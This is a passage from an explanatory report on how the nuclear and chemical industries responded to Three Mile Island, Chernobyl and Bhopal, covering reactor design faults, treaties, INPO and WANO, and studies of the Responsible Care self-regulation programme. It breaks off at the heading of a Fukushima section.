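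A low rate of unplanned outages is only one sign of safety, and a plant with few outages can still have a dangerous fault. Three Mile Island's undamaged first reactor had the lowest outage risk of all the plants before 1979, even though it had the same valve flaw as the reactor next to it.

### Other explanations for the improvement

Reactors often run better as they age and their staff gain experience. This improvement usually slows after about ten years, but these plants improved faster in their second decade. Chance may account for some of the gap between the best and worst plants, because an unusually bad record tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Chance would not, however, halve the average risk across the group.

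INPO's effect is much harder to separate from the NRC's. Both organisations worked on every plant and explicitly aimed to reduce scrams, and in the late 1980s the NRC kept several plants closed for years. No group of American plants was under only one of them, so the study can't measure their separate contributions. The last period also begins in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster, so some of the later improvement may be a response to that instead.

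The regulatory changes that followed Three Mile Island also gave companies a financial reason to avoid breakdowns. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a natural experiment in which federal safety regulation suddenly became stricter and state regulators increasingly refused to let companies pass on their costs to customers. In the 27 plants that improved significantly, fewer outages saved about $48 million a year in replacement electricity. This incentive makes the fall in outages weaker evidence that companies would adopt a precaution that only cost them money.

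Some costly precautions did wait a long time. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who* found that some safety issues the NRC had marked as high priority remained unresolved for nearly twenty years after the accident. Later gains in output are not clear evidence of learning either. Plants went from producing about 80% of their possible output to about 90% soon after a new maintenance rule in 1996, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Maintenance* points out that they did so partly by servicing safety equipment while the reactor was running, when that equipment might be needed.

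Davis-Besse itself missed a warning from other plants in 2001. Inspectors elsewhere had found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, and the NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to check theirs by the end of the year. But it let Davis-Besse run until 16 February 2002 in return for extra precautions, which critics attacked in a document published by the anti-nuclear group NIRS (2002). When workers inspected the lid, they found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel.

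### New reactors and reactions abroad

Opponents and supporters of nuclear power both exaggerate when they say, as they often do, that Three Mile Island ended reactor construction in the United States. Companies had already cancelled many planned reactors before the 1979 accident, as AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) notes, when demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and building costs were rising. More cancellations followed the accident, and the NRC approved no new reactors until 2012. But companies finished many of the reactors already under way, and the number of operating plants grew by 66% in the decade after the accident. The industry therefore had more plants to make safe, and companies that already belonged to INPO ran most of them.

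Other countries heard about the accident quickly. According to The Option Space, the American government sent the NRC's reports to many of them, and France and the Netherlands sent observers. Germany planned safety meetings, and in Sweden the accident intensified an existing dispute over nuclear power. Regulators in several countries revised their operator training and emergency plans. Governments did not negotiate a new treaty, because the radiation had not crossed a border and the failures seemed specific to the United States.

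Soviet officials went further and dismissed the accident as a product of capitalism. They said that American companies had put profit before safety and that nothing similar could happen in a Soviet plant. This distancing rested partly on a real difference, because many Soviet reactors had a design quite unlike Three Mile Island's. But the Soviet Union also ran pressurised-water reactors of the same general type, and operators in any reactor can misread their instruments. Information about the accident was also available. In January 1980, a workshop on managing reactor accidents discussed Three Mile Island at IIASA, a research institute near Vienna that the Soviet Union and the United States had founded with other countries.

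In 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, began to offer its members reviews similar to INPO's inspections. Teams of foreign experts visited a plant, reviewed how its staff ran it and recommended improvements. However, the agency could send a team only if the government asked for one, and it had no power to enforce the recommendations. The Soviet Union did not invite a team before 1986.

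## Chernobyl and the spread of nuclear safety rules across borders

On 26 April 1986, a power surge destroyed the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government took 36 hours to tell local residents. It admitted the accident publicly only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation.

### Two faults in one design

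A nuclear chain reaction depends on neutrons, particles that fly out of one splitting uranium atom and split others. Slow neutrons do this much better than fast ones. In most Western reactors the cooling water slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction weakens if the water boils away. The reactor at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet type that uses graphite to slow the neutrons. Its water carries away heat but also absorbs some neutrons. When the water turns to steam, more neutrons survive, the power rises, and the extra heat boils more water.

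*Reactivity* measures how strongly a chain reaction tends to grow. Engineers often express it in units of β, the small share of neutrons that are released late, some many seconds after an atom splits. Below 1β, the reaction can grow only with the help of these late neutrons, which leaves time to control it. Above 1β, it no longer needs them, and the power can multiply in a fraction of a second. Losing all the water from an RBMK with partly used fuel would have added 4β to 5β, according to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). The designers had calculated that reactivity would rise by only 2β and then fall below zero, which would shut the reactor down.

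The other fault was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. A length of graphite hung below each rod. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power at the bottom of the core briefly rose. A rod took 18 seconds to go in fully.

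On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power dropped unexpectedly, and to bring it back up they withdrew almost all the control rods. The rules required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but they had only six to eight. They probably didn't know this, because the computer that calculated the number was 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes. They also didn't know that the rule protected the reactor from a runaway, and thought it was there to keep the power evenly spread. Calculations after the accident showed that with the equivalent of seven rods in the core, an emergency shutdown would increase reactivity for the first eight seconds, and the power surged just after the operators started one.

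### What Soviet engineers already knew

Soviet engineers had seen signs of both faults before. On 30 November 1975, an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, destroyed a fuel channel (one of the pipes that hold the fuel) and released radioactivity. The operators there had also let the margin fall well below 15 rods. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel, but a commission at the ministry responsible for the design understood that the design was to blame. In 1976 it called for urgent work on the shutdown system. The designers changed the fuel and added automatic controls to make the power steadier, but nobody told the operators of other RBMKs the real cause of the accident. The committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the same ministry until 1984.

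The fault in the rods showed up in late 1983, during start-up tests at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's fourth reactor. This time the chief designer informed the other plants, promised better rods, and recommended that operators leave some of the existing ones partly inserted. The plants never received the better rods or adopted the recommendation. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the IAEA, found a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The recommendation was also badly designed. A Soviet commission calculated in 1991 that it would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods, lower than on the night of the accident.

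Secrecy therefore explains only part of the failure. It kept operators from learning the lesson of Leningrad, but the plants did receive the news from Ignalina, and nobody made them act on it.

The secrecy continued after the accident. In August 1986, Soviet experts told a meeting at the IAEA in Vienna that the staff had caused the disaster through an extremely improbable series of violations. They said nothing about the rods, and INSAG accepted their account. Western analysts then tried to reproduce the power surge on computers. Some found that boiling alone could not explain it, and their search for another cause led them to the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the fault in 1987.

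In 1992 INSAG published a revised account, in which it put more of the blame on the reactor's design and found that some of the supposed violations had broken no rule. For example, the staff ran the test at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700, but no regulation at the time forbade running at such low power. INSAG still thought the staff had acted unwisely, above all by changing the test as they went along. Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge that night, went to prison for his part in the accident. He disputed even the revised account in Nuclear Engineering International.

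The exact sequence of events in the accident may never be certain. In three Soviet computer models, the initial surge peaked at anywhere from 3.5 to 80 times the starting power, and none of the models reproduced the alarms that the instruments recorded. INSAG argued that it hardly mattered which of the two faults had been decisive, since either could have destroyed a reactor and both needed fixing.

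### The reactors that kept running

Soviet engineers began to fix both faults while their government was still blaming the operators. Within about six weeks of the accident, they had announced that operators would keep the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core, the minimum margin would double to 30 rods, and every RBMK would get extra neutron absorbers. Over the next few years they fitted new rods that left no column of water underneath, added 24 separate emergency rods that drop in less than 2.5 seconds, and began switching to richer fuel. They reported that the effect of losing the water had fallen to about 1β. The fixes came quickly in part because engineers had proposed several of them in the 1970s.

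INSAG reported these refits as what Soviet officials had told it. Even after the work, six of the oldest reactors had no strong compartments to hold in the steam and radioactivity from a break in a large pipe, so the engineers relied on checking the pipes more thoroughly.

Chernobyl's other three reactors went back into service (Bellona, *Rosatom advances nuclear projects abroad*, 2022), and the last of them ran until 2000. Lithuania closed its two RBMKs in 2004 and 2009 because the European Union had made this a condition of membership. Russia was under no such pressure and needed the electricity. The Leningrad plant supplies more than 55% of the power used in and around St Petersburg (World Nuclear News, *Leningrad 4 given five-year life extension licence*). In January 2026 the Russian regulator extended Leningrad 4's licence to 2030, which could give the reactor a working life of up to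 50 years (Kraev, *Russia Extends Leningrad-4 Nuclear Plant Operating Licence For Five Years*, 2026). The last RBMKs should close by the mid-2030s (World Nuclear Association, *Russia*).

The absence of RBMK explosions since 1986 is weaker evidence that the refits worked than it seems. Based on the reactors' opening and closing dates, RBMKs ran for roughly 80 reactor-years before the accident and have run for about 480 since. If the risk had stayed constant, a single accident in those 560 reactor-years would have had about a one-in-seven chance of happening in the first 80. Physical tests provide better evidence. Engineers measured the effect of steam on reactivity before and after the refits, and tested the fast rods at full scale in 1987 and 1988.

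### Treaties and visiting inspectors

Governments agreed on two treaties on 26 September 1986, five months after the accident. The IAEA already had lawyers and technical experts, and the Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to set up a new organisation first.

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires a state to immediately notify, directly or through the IAEA, any country that its accident might affect. The state must say when and where the accident happened and what is known about the release. The *Convention on Assistance* sets out how a state can ask for help after an accident. A state that receives a request must answer promptly but doesn't have to send anything. Neither treaty includes a penalty. A state can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any member can opt out of that procedure when it joins.

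Both treaties deal with what happens after an accident, and neither would have required the Soviet Union to modify its reactors. That probably helped governments agree so quickly, since promising to warn neighbouring countries is much easier than rebuilding a reactor.

A treaty on the safety of the plants themselves took eight years after Chernobyl. Many governments regarded reactor safety as their own business. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, wrote in the foreword to the agency's *The safety of nuclear power* (1992) that states "can only be advised" and remain fully responsible for their plants. Governments adopted the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* in June 1994, and it came into force in October 1996. Its members must have a nuclear regulator that is separate from the bodies promoting nuclear power. They must also review their existing plants, make all reasonably practicable improvements,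 and plan to close any plant they cannot bring up to standard.

The duty to close a plant is weak, because a government may consider its need for electricity in setting the date. Every three years, each member submits a report on its plants and answers questions from the others at a meeting in Vienna. A country that ignores criticism from other members faces embarrassment but no fine or suspension. The prospect of joining the European Union gave Lithuania a much stronger incentive to close its reactors.

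The companies and state enterprises that run nuclear plants set up a shared safety body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), at a meeting in Moscow in May 1989. They modelled it partly on INPO, the American industry's inspection body. Members agree to report unusual events to one another, and teams of staff from other members visit their plants and recommend improvements. At first these visits were voluntary. The teams' reports to the operator are confidential, which encourages frankness but prevents the public from checking whether the operator has acted on them.

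Western operators had good reason to help Soviet ones, since Chernobyl had damaged the reputation of nuclear power everywhere, but they had no power over each other. The NRC and the industry's insurer backed INPO, whereas WANO had no world regulator or common insurer and depended on each country's authorities. Before 1986, a network like WANO in the Soviet Union could have told Chernobyl's operators about the accident at the Leningrad plant, but only if the ministry had let that plant report the true cause.

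### "It could not happen here"

Western nuclear companies and their supporters responded to public alarm by pointing out how unusual the RBMK was. According to the European Nuclear Society, nobody had built one outside the Soviet Union, and no other country would have licensed it because it was prone to power surges and lacked a full containment structure.

The reply was largely right about this particular kind of explosion. In an ordinary Western water-cooled reactor, boiling reduces the power, and a strong containment building surrounds the core, which is partly why so little radiation escaped at Three Mile Island.

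Some North American reactors shared some features with the RBMK, the Chernobyl design. Canada's heavy-water reactors also gain some reactivity when they lose coolant, but Canadian regulators license them because they have two fast, independent shutdown systems. The RBMK was dangerous because the surge in reactivity was large and its control rods were slow and could make the surge worse. The American government owned a reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, that also used graphite with water cooling and had no full containment building. It shut that reactor down for safety improvements in January 1987 and never restarted it.

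The reply became distancing when people used it to dismiss the accident's other lessons. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Western spokesmen stressed the differences in design while also repeating the Soviet claim that the operators were to blame. Blaming the operators weakened the argument from design, because Western plants also had operators who could make mistakes. Warnings had failed in the West too, even without Soviet censorship, since the lesson of Davis-Besse never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

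Some countries drew a broader lesson from Chernobyl. West Germany created a federal ministry for the environment and nuclear safety within six weeks of the accident. German reactors could not have exploded as Chernobyl's did, but their cores could have melted for other reasons, so the country's reactor experts recommended filtered vents, which let operators relieve the pressure in a containment building while trapping most of the radioactive material.

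### Fewer reactors or safer ones

A country that becomes afraid of nuclear accidents can respond with caution, by making each reactor safer, or with avoidance, by having fewer reactors. Italy closed its plants after voters rejected nuclear power in a 1987 referendum. Worldwide, 409 reactors opened in the 32 years before Chernobyl and 194 in the three decades after it, according to The Guardian's *Has the Chernobyl disaster affected the number of nuclear plants built* (2016).

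Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, tried to measure how much of the slowdown was due to Chernobyl and what it cost. They took the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant and used the model

y = a + b × P

where y is the change in a country's number of operating reactors in a given year, a is that country's usual growth, and P is 0 before Chernobyl and 1 afterwards. The estimate of b was −0.30, meaning that after the accident the average country added 0.30 fewer reactors a year. In the 15 democracies the drop was 0.70, while in the other countries there was no clear change, although a smaller drop appeared once they allowed for income or for each country's long-term trend.

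One explanation for why fewer reactors were built after Chernobyl is that coal, oil and gas producers exploited the public's fear. In the United States, fossil fuel companies' donations to politicians rose by about 40% relative to other companies' donations in the election cycle of the accident, though the statistical evidence for this rise is weak. Donations also became associated with votes against nuclear power, especially when votes were close. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to make many more speeches against nuclear energy than other members did, while members sponsored by other unions showed no such increase. The miners' members did not similarly increase their speeches on hospitals, health, clean water and clean air, so a general worry about public safety probably doesn't explain the change. These comparisons show how some politicians behaved, but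 not how many reactors their behaviour prevented.

To estimate the years of life lost, Makarin and colleagues first multiplied 0.30 reactors by 34 countries and 38 years, which gives 389 missing reactors. They then used satellite data to estimate how air pollution changes in the nearest city when a nuclear plant opens, and calculated that each plant saves about 816,000 years of life by replacing dirtier fuels. Multiplying that figure by 389 gives about 318 million lost years of life. The number of deaths would be smaller, since one early death can account for many lost years.

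They warn against taking the figure literally, and there are several reasons to think that it is too high or at least very uncertain:

- The model attributes every change after 1986 to Chernobyl. But reactors take years to build, so many that would have opened in the late 1980s depended on decisions made before the accident. The last American order dates from 1978, before even Three Mile Island, according to *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. Even so, the estimate blames Chernobyl for 173 missing American reactors.
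- The result depends heavily on the version of the model. With an allowance for national income, b is −0.68, and the same multiplication gives about 880 missing reactors, twice as many as the world has now.
- The 389 are reactors, but the pollution estimate is for whole plants, which often have several reactors each. Multiplying one by the other counts some of the benefit more than once.
- The calculation gives every missing reactor the same saving, whether it would have opened in 1987 or 2023. The pollution data begin only in 2001.

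Avoiding nuclear power may still have caused many deaths, because burning coal kills people every year even without accidents. But a full comparison would also have to subtract the harm from possible meltdowns at the reactors that were never built, which Makarin and colleagues could not estimate. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) treats the accident as one of several causes of the slowdown, and the record of American reactor orders supports that view.

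Avoidance may have made the remaining reactors more dangerous. After Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years relative to reactors elsewhere, as companies kept old ones running instead of replacing them. Makarin and colleagues found that older reactors and older designs have more small accidents. Designers' calculations put the risk of core damage at about 1,000 per 100 million reactor-years for the older generation and at most 60 for the newer designs, the first of which opened in 1996. If those calculations are right, a country that replaced ten old reactors with twenty new ones would have about an eighth of the risk.

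## Bhopal and the chemical industry

In the early hours of 3 December 1984, about 40 tons of poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, and killed thousands of people in nearby neighbourhoods. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. About 1,500 companies made chemicals in the United States, while a few dozen ran the country's nuclear plants, so many more companies had to learn from Bhopal than from Three Mile Island.

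### The gas release

The gas was methyl isocyanate (MIC), an ingredient of the pesticide Sevin. MIC is a liquid that boils at 39°C and reacts violently with water. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that the plant at first only mixed pesticides from ingredients imported in fairly small quantities, and that the city had zoned the site for light industry. Competition then led the company to make the ingredients itself, which was more dangerous. By 1984, crop failures had left Indian farmers with little money for pesticides, and the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity. In July the local managers received orders to close it and prepare it for sale.

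On the night of 2 December, about a ton of water got into a tank that held some 40 tons of methyl isocyanate. At 11 p.m. an operator noticed a small leak and rising pressure. A refrigeration unit should have kept the tank cool, but staff had drained its coolant for use in another part of the plant. Three weeks earlier they had also turned off the scrubber, which was meant to neutralise any escaping gas. The flare for burning off gas that got past the scrubber had been out of action for three months. At about 1 a.m. a safety valve gave way, and the gas drifted over the city as people slept.

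The scrubber and the flare were probably too small to stop the whole release even in working order, though refrigeration would have slowed the reaction. Broughton says a faulty valve let in water that was being used to clean pipes. Union Carbide blames sabotage, which many independent sources have disputed and which would not explain why all three safeguards were out of service.

Nobody knows how many people died. The first official count was 2,259, and Broughton puts the immediate deaths at 3,800. Other estimates reach 10,000 for the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 for premature deaths over the next two decades. The early counts are uncertain because families buried or cremated many bodies before anyone recorded them. Later deaths are even harder to count because researchers lost track of many survivors who left Bhopal, and because someone who dies of lung disease ten years after the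 leak might have died of it anyway.

The financial penalty was small for a disaster of this size. The families of the dead received an average of about $2,200, and Union Carbide's shares rose by 7% when it announced its settlement with the Indian government. Fear of a similar settlement was therefore unlikely to make other companies much more careful.

### The sister plant in West Virginia

In September 1984, three months before the disaster, a Union Carbide safety team warned the managers of the company's other MIC plant, at Institute, West Virginia, that a runaway reaction could destroy an MIC storage tank before staff could stop it. The company did not send this warning to Bhopal. Rivalry between companies cannot explain this, since both plants had the same parent.

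After the disaster, Union Carbide assured Americans that the same thing could not happen at its Institute plant. The two plants did differ. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* describes lower standards of design and operation at Bhopal, made worse by cuts in staffing, training and maintenance. The company also spent about $5 million on extra safety equipment at Institute before it resumed making MIC there in May 1985.

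On 11 August 1985, a cloud of other chemicals, mainly a solvent and aldicarb oxime, an ingredient of another pesticide, escaped from the Institute plant. It sent about 135 people to hospital but killed no one. The plant had a computer system for predicting where a gas cloud would go, but nobody had programmed it for aldicarb oxime, and the staff took about 20 minutes to alert the local authorities. The leak was a warning that Americans could not dismiss as a result of Indian conditions, and it showed that the company had prepared mainly for a repeat of Bhopal.

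### New laws and a new safety body

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986, less than two years after Bhopal. The law requires companies to tell local emergency planners which dangerous chemicals they store. Larger plants must also report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release in a year, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures in its *Toxics Release Inventory*.

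The inventory allowed newspapers and neighbours to compare polluters for the first time. In 1988 Monsanto, one of the largest chemical companies, promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that emissions across the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. But the inventory mostly measures routine pollution, so a plant can report tiny emissions and still store enough toxic chemicals in one tank to poison a town.

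Rules about the tanks themselves took longer. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required companies to analyse what could go wrong in a dangerous process, write operating procedures, train staff and check the equipment before starting it up. In 1996 the EPA also required them to plan for the worst possible release. Bhopal helped bring about these rules, but by then the United States had had disasters of its own. An explosion at a Phillips plant near Houston killed 23 workers in October 1989, and Congress ordered both sets of rules the following year.

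After Bhopal, European governments strengthened the Seveso directive, which they had adopted in 1982, six years after a chemical plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin over nearby homes. In 1987 they lowered several of the quantities at which its strictest duties applied, and the threshold for MIC became 150 kilograms, a tiny fraction of what the Bhopal tank had held. A new version in 1996 required governments to consider the distance between dangerous plants and homes when approving new building.

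India passed a broad Environment Protection Act in 1986 and tightened its factory law in 1987. *Establishing the National Institute for Research in Environmental Health, India* also lists hazardous waste rules from 1989, compulsory environmental assessments from 1994 and emergency planning rules from 1996. Enforcement was much weaker than the legislation. Broughton found that in the two decades after the disaster, governments generally put economic growth ahead of the environment.

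In 1985, before any government had passed a law in response to Bhopal, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety. Its member companies pool their experience and write guidelines for preventing fires, explosions and leaks, but the center has no power to make a company follow them.

Several multinational companies announced in the late 1980s that they would apply the same standards everywhere, but they did not do so consistently. The British company ICI paid more attention to safety at its Indian subsidiary, which came to spend 30–40% of its capital budget on environmental projects but still had lower standards than its parent. DuPont, which wanted to build a nylon plant in India, negotiated a clause that freed it from all liability for an accident. It had learned from Bhopal how to protect itself from lawsuits, but the clause did nothing to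 protect the people who would live near the plant. Local opposition and what the company called financial concerns eventually ended the project.

### Storing less of a dangerous chemical

A company that keeps only a small stock of a chemical doesn't have to rely on a scrubber to prevent a disaster. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz had made this argument in 1978 with the slogan "What you don't have, can't leak". Some large German and Japanese companies were already refusing to store methyl isocyanate (MIC) in large tanks. After Bhopal, DuPont developed a process for its pesticide plant at La Porte, Texas, that made MIC and used it up almost at once.

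Smaller stocks can have drawbacks, such as more frequent deliveries by road or rail. They also don't reduce the risk from other chemicals on the site. In 2014 a different toxic gas leaked inside the same pesticide unit at La Porte and killed four workers.

The Institute plant had made and stored MIC since 1966. In the late 2000s the German company Bayer, by then its owner, kept about 200,000 pounds there, more than twice the amount in the Bhopal tank.

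On 28 August 2008, a steel vessel full of pesticide waste overheated and exploded at Institute, killing two workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011) describes failures that OSHA's 1992 rule should have prevented. Bayer had not analysed the hazards thoroughly and was in a hurry to resume production after long maintenance. Staff started the unit before they had finished checking the equipment and bypassed an automatic lock that would have prevented the reaction, as they had done before with managers' knowledge. The MIC detectors in that unit were not working, but Bayer's emergency staff assumed they were working and announced that no MIC had escaped. For an hour the company refused to tell the local authorities what was burning.

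A methyl isocyanate (MIC) storage tank stood about 70 feet from the explosion, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). Debris hit the steel shield around it. The Chemical Safety Board calculated that the shield would have protected the tank even if the vessel thrown by the explosion had hit it, but that a blow near the top could have pushed the frame into a pipe and released MIC.

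This near miss brought changes that Bhopal had not. According to ISHN, a safety magazine, Bayer promised to cut its stock of MIC to 40,000 pounds and to stop storing it above ground. The EPA then cancelled its approval of aldicarb, one of the pesticides that Bayer made with MIC, and in January 2011 the company announced that it would give up these pesticides within about 18 months. It still planned to restart production in the meantime, but residents sued, a federal judge temporarily blocked the restart, and in March Bayer abandoned the plan.

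Bayer gave up methyl isocyanate (MIC) more than 26 years after Bhopal, and safety was only one of the reasons. The Chemical Safety Board's chairman understood that Bayer had dropped the products made with MIC "for its own business reasons". If those products had been more profitable, Bayer might well have kept a smaller stock of MIC for many more years.

### Responsible Care

Bhopal damaged the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) measured this by the effect of 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000 on the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one company reduced the value of others in the same line of business by about 0.3% over five days. After Bhopal, the loss was about 1.1%.

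The American industry responded with a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care, which its trade association (now the American Chemistry Council) adopted in 1988–89 and made a condition of membership. Members had to follow six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, plant safety, emergency planning and other matters. The codes specified what kinds of systems companies had to have but did not set targets, so a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a process or by using less paper in its offices.

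Enforcement was light. Each chief executive signed the company's annual assessment of its own progress, and at regional meetings the heads of leading companies pressed the laggards to improve. The association could expel a member but never had. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Unlike INPO, the association did not inspect its members.

After the programme began, accidents at one company no longer noticeably reduced the share prices of others. Barnett and King found that this was because accidents at member companies did less damage to other companies' share prices, and they suggest that members had become better at informing the public. If so, the programme may have weakened the pressure that led companies to create it, because they now had less to lose from a careless member.

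### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested the programme with data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and then calculated

relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

where the prediction is what plants of the same size in the same line of business usually released that year. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members in the first place. In a simple comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. A second model compared each company with itself over time, and there membership had no significant effect. That model is a weak test, because only the few companies that joined or left during the period could reveal an effect. But neither model gave any sign that members improved faster.

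Members and non-members may differ in ways that these comparisons miss. Companies whose pollution is unusually hard to reduce, for example, might join for help or good publicity, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this problem with *instrumental variables*, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but should not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. Suppose that local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then requires less extra work from Dow, but the pressure in New Jersey does not itself change what a Dow plant in Louisiana releases. If such pressure leads companies to join and pollution at their other plants changes, the programme is the likely cause.

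They applied this method to 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so such an increase would cancel three to four years of that decline. The exact figure is uncertain. In an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, which used a smaller sample, membership made no difference on average in most versions of the model and raised air pollution relative to plant size by 7–9% in a few. No version showed members reducing their pollution on average.

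### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists reached a more favourable result in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. They examined 304 accidents that each killed at least one person or put three in hospital, at 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members tended to run larger and more dangerous plants, so the fair comparison is between their accident rate and the rate the same plants would have had without the programme.

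Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used as their instrument the share of a company's toxic emissions made up of certain air pollutants. Federal law was already forcing companies to cut these pollutants, so companies that released a lot of them could join at little extra cost. The equipment for cleaning exhaust air should have little effect on explosions or falls. Using this instrument, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants owned by members, a reduction of 69%.

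That figure is probably too high. It implies that without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, almost four times the rate at non-members. The statistical evidence is also weak, because the result is significant only at the 10% level, and the study found no clear effect on fatal accidents. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, a little under 30% when compared with the members' actual rate.

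The programme could have reduced accidents without reducing pollution because the two goals cost companies different amounts. An accident can lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent some accidents just by paying more attention. Workers also have an obvious interest in preventing them. To cut pollution, a company often has to buy new equipment, and it may gain nothing if the law permits the emissions. Self-regulation seems to have worked best where companies already had a selfish reason to improve, as roughly happened with unplanned outages at American nuclear plants.

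The benefit doesn't seem to have lasted. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) used a similar method for 1995–2010 and found no significant difference in accidents between members and non-members. It suggests that the programme helped only in its early years, or that other companies caught up. The second explanation fits the history of the law. Government rules covered only 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 but 75% by 2002, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). If non-members caught up because the law made them, the gap closed because more of the industry became cautious, which is good news.

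### Outside audits

The association decided in 2002 that independent auditors would have to certify every member. The audits began in 2005, and all members had to complete their first by the end of 2007. The association was responding to years of criticism. In 1998, for example, campaigners asked members' plants for safety and environmental information that the programme required them to share, and only a quarter were willing and able to provide it.

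Economists tested the audits by comparing changes in the two groups:

effect of audits = (change among members after 2005) − (change among non-members after 2005)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new law or a recession. Vidovic and colleagues found no discernible effect on emissions in the published version of their study (2019), which covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic likewise found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. Serious accidents are so rare that a study of this size could easily miss a modest improvement, but it would probably have detected a large one.

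The auditors mainly checked whether a company had a proper system for managing safety and pollution, and set no limit on what the plant could release. The audits therefore made the codes harder to ignore but not much more demanding. Nobody has been able to test what real sanctions would have achieved, because the association never used its strongest sanction.

### Accidents since Bhopal

Between 2004 and 2013, American plants covered by the EPA's 1996 rule reported more than 1,500 accidents, or about 150 a year. The accidents killed nearly 60 people, and about 17,000 were injured or sought medical treatment. From 2016 to 2020, the plants reported about 100 accidents a year. The decline is encouraging, but the figures leave out some dangerous chemicals.

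Ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode, is the clearest example. In 2001 a stockpile exploded in Toulouse, France, killing about 30 people, and two years later the European Union tightened the Seveso directive's limits on the chemical. The EPA did not add it to the list of chemicals its rule covers. In 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killing 15 people. The EPA strengthened other parts of the rule in 2017 but still did not add ammonium nitrate. The first Trump administration reversed most of those changes in 2019, and the Biden administration introduced a stricter version in 2024. In 2025 the second Trump administration began to reconsider that version and proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board.

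India has no comparable public count of chemical accidents. Its labour ministry recorded about 1,100 deaths a year in registered factories of every kind between 2017 and 2020. Some of the accidents closely resemble Bhopal. In May 2020 a tank of styrene, a liquid used to make plastic, overheated at a plant in Visakhapatnam that had been idle during the Covid lockdown. The vapour killed 12 people in the surrounding area. State investigators found that staff had been switching off the refrigeration at night, that the tank contained too little of the chemical that keeps styrene stable, and that nobody had sounded the sirens. The plant had also run for years without the environmental clearance that Indian law requires.

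Other Indian accidents have little in common with Bhopal. In January 2022 gas killed six people in Surat when a tanker driver apparently dumped chemical waste illegally into a drain. In June 2025 an explosion at a drug-ingredient factory near Hyderabad killed 54 people, nearly all of them workers.

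## Fukushima and the lessons that had not travelled

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan knocked out all six power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, and diesel generators started up to power their cooling. About 45 minutes later a tsunami flooded the plant. Over the next few days all three reactors lost their cooling and their cores melted.

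### A wave higher than the design allowed for

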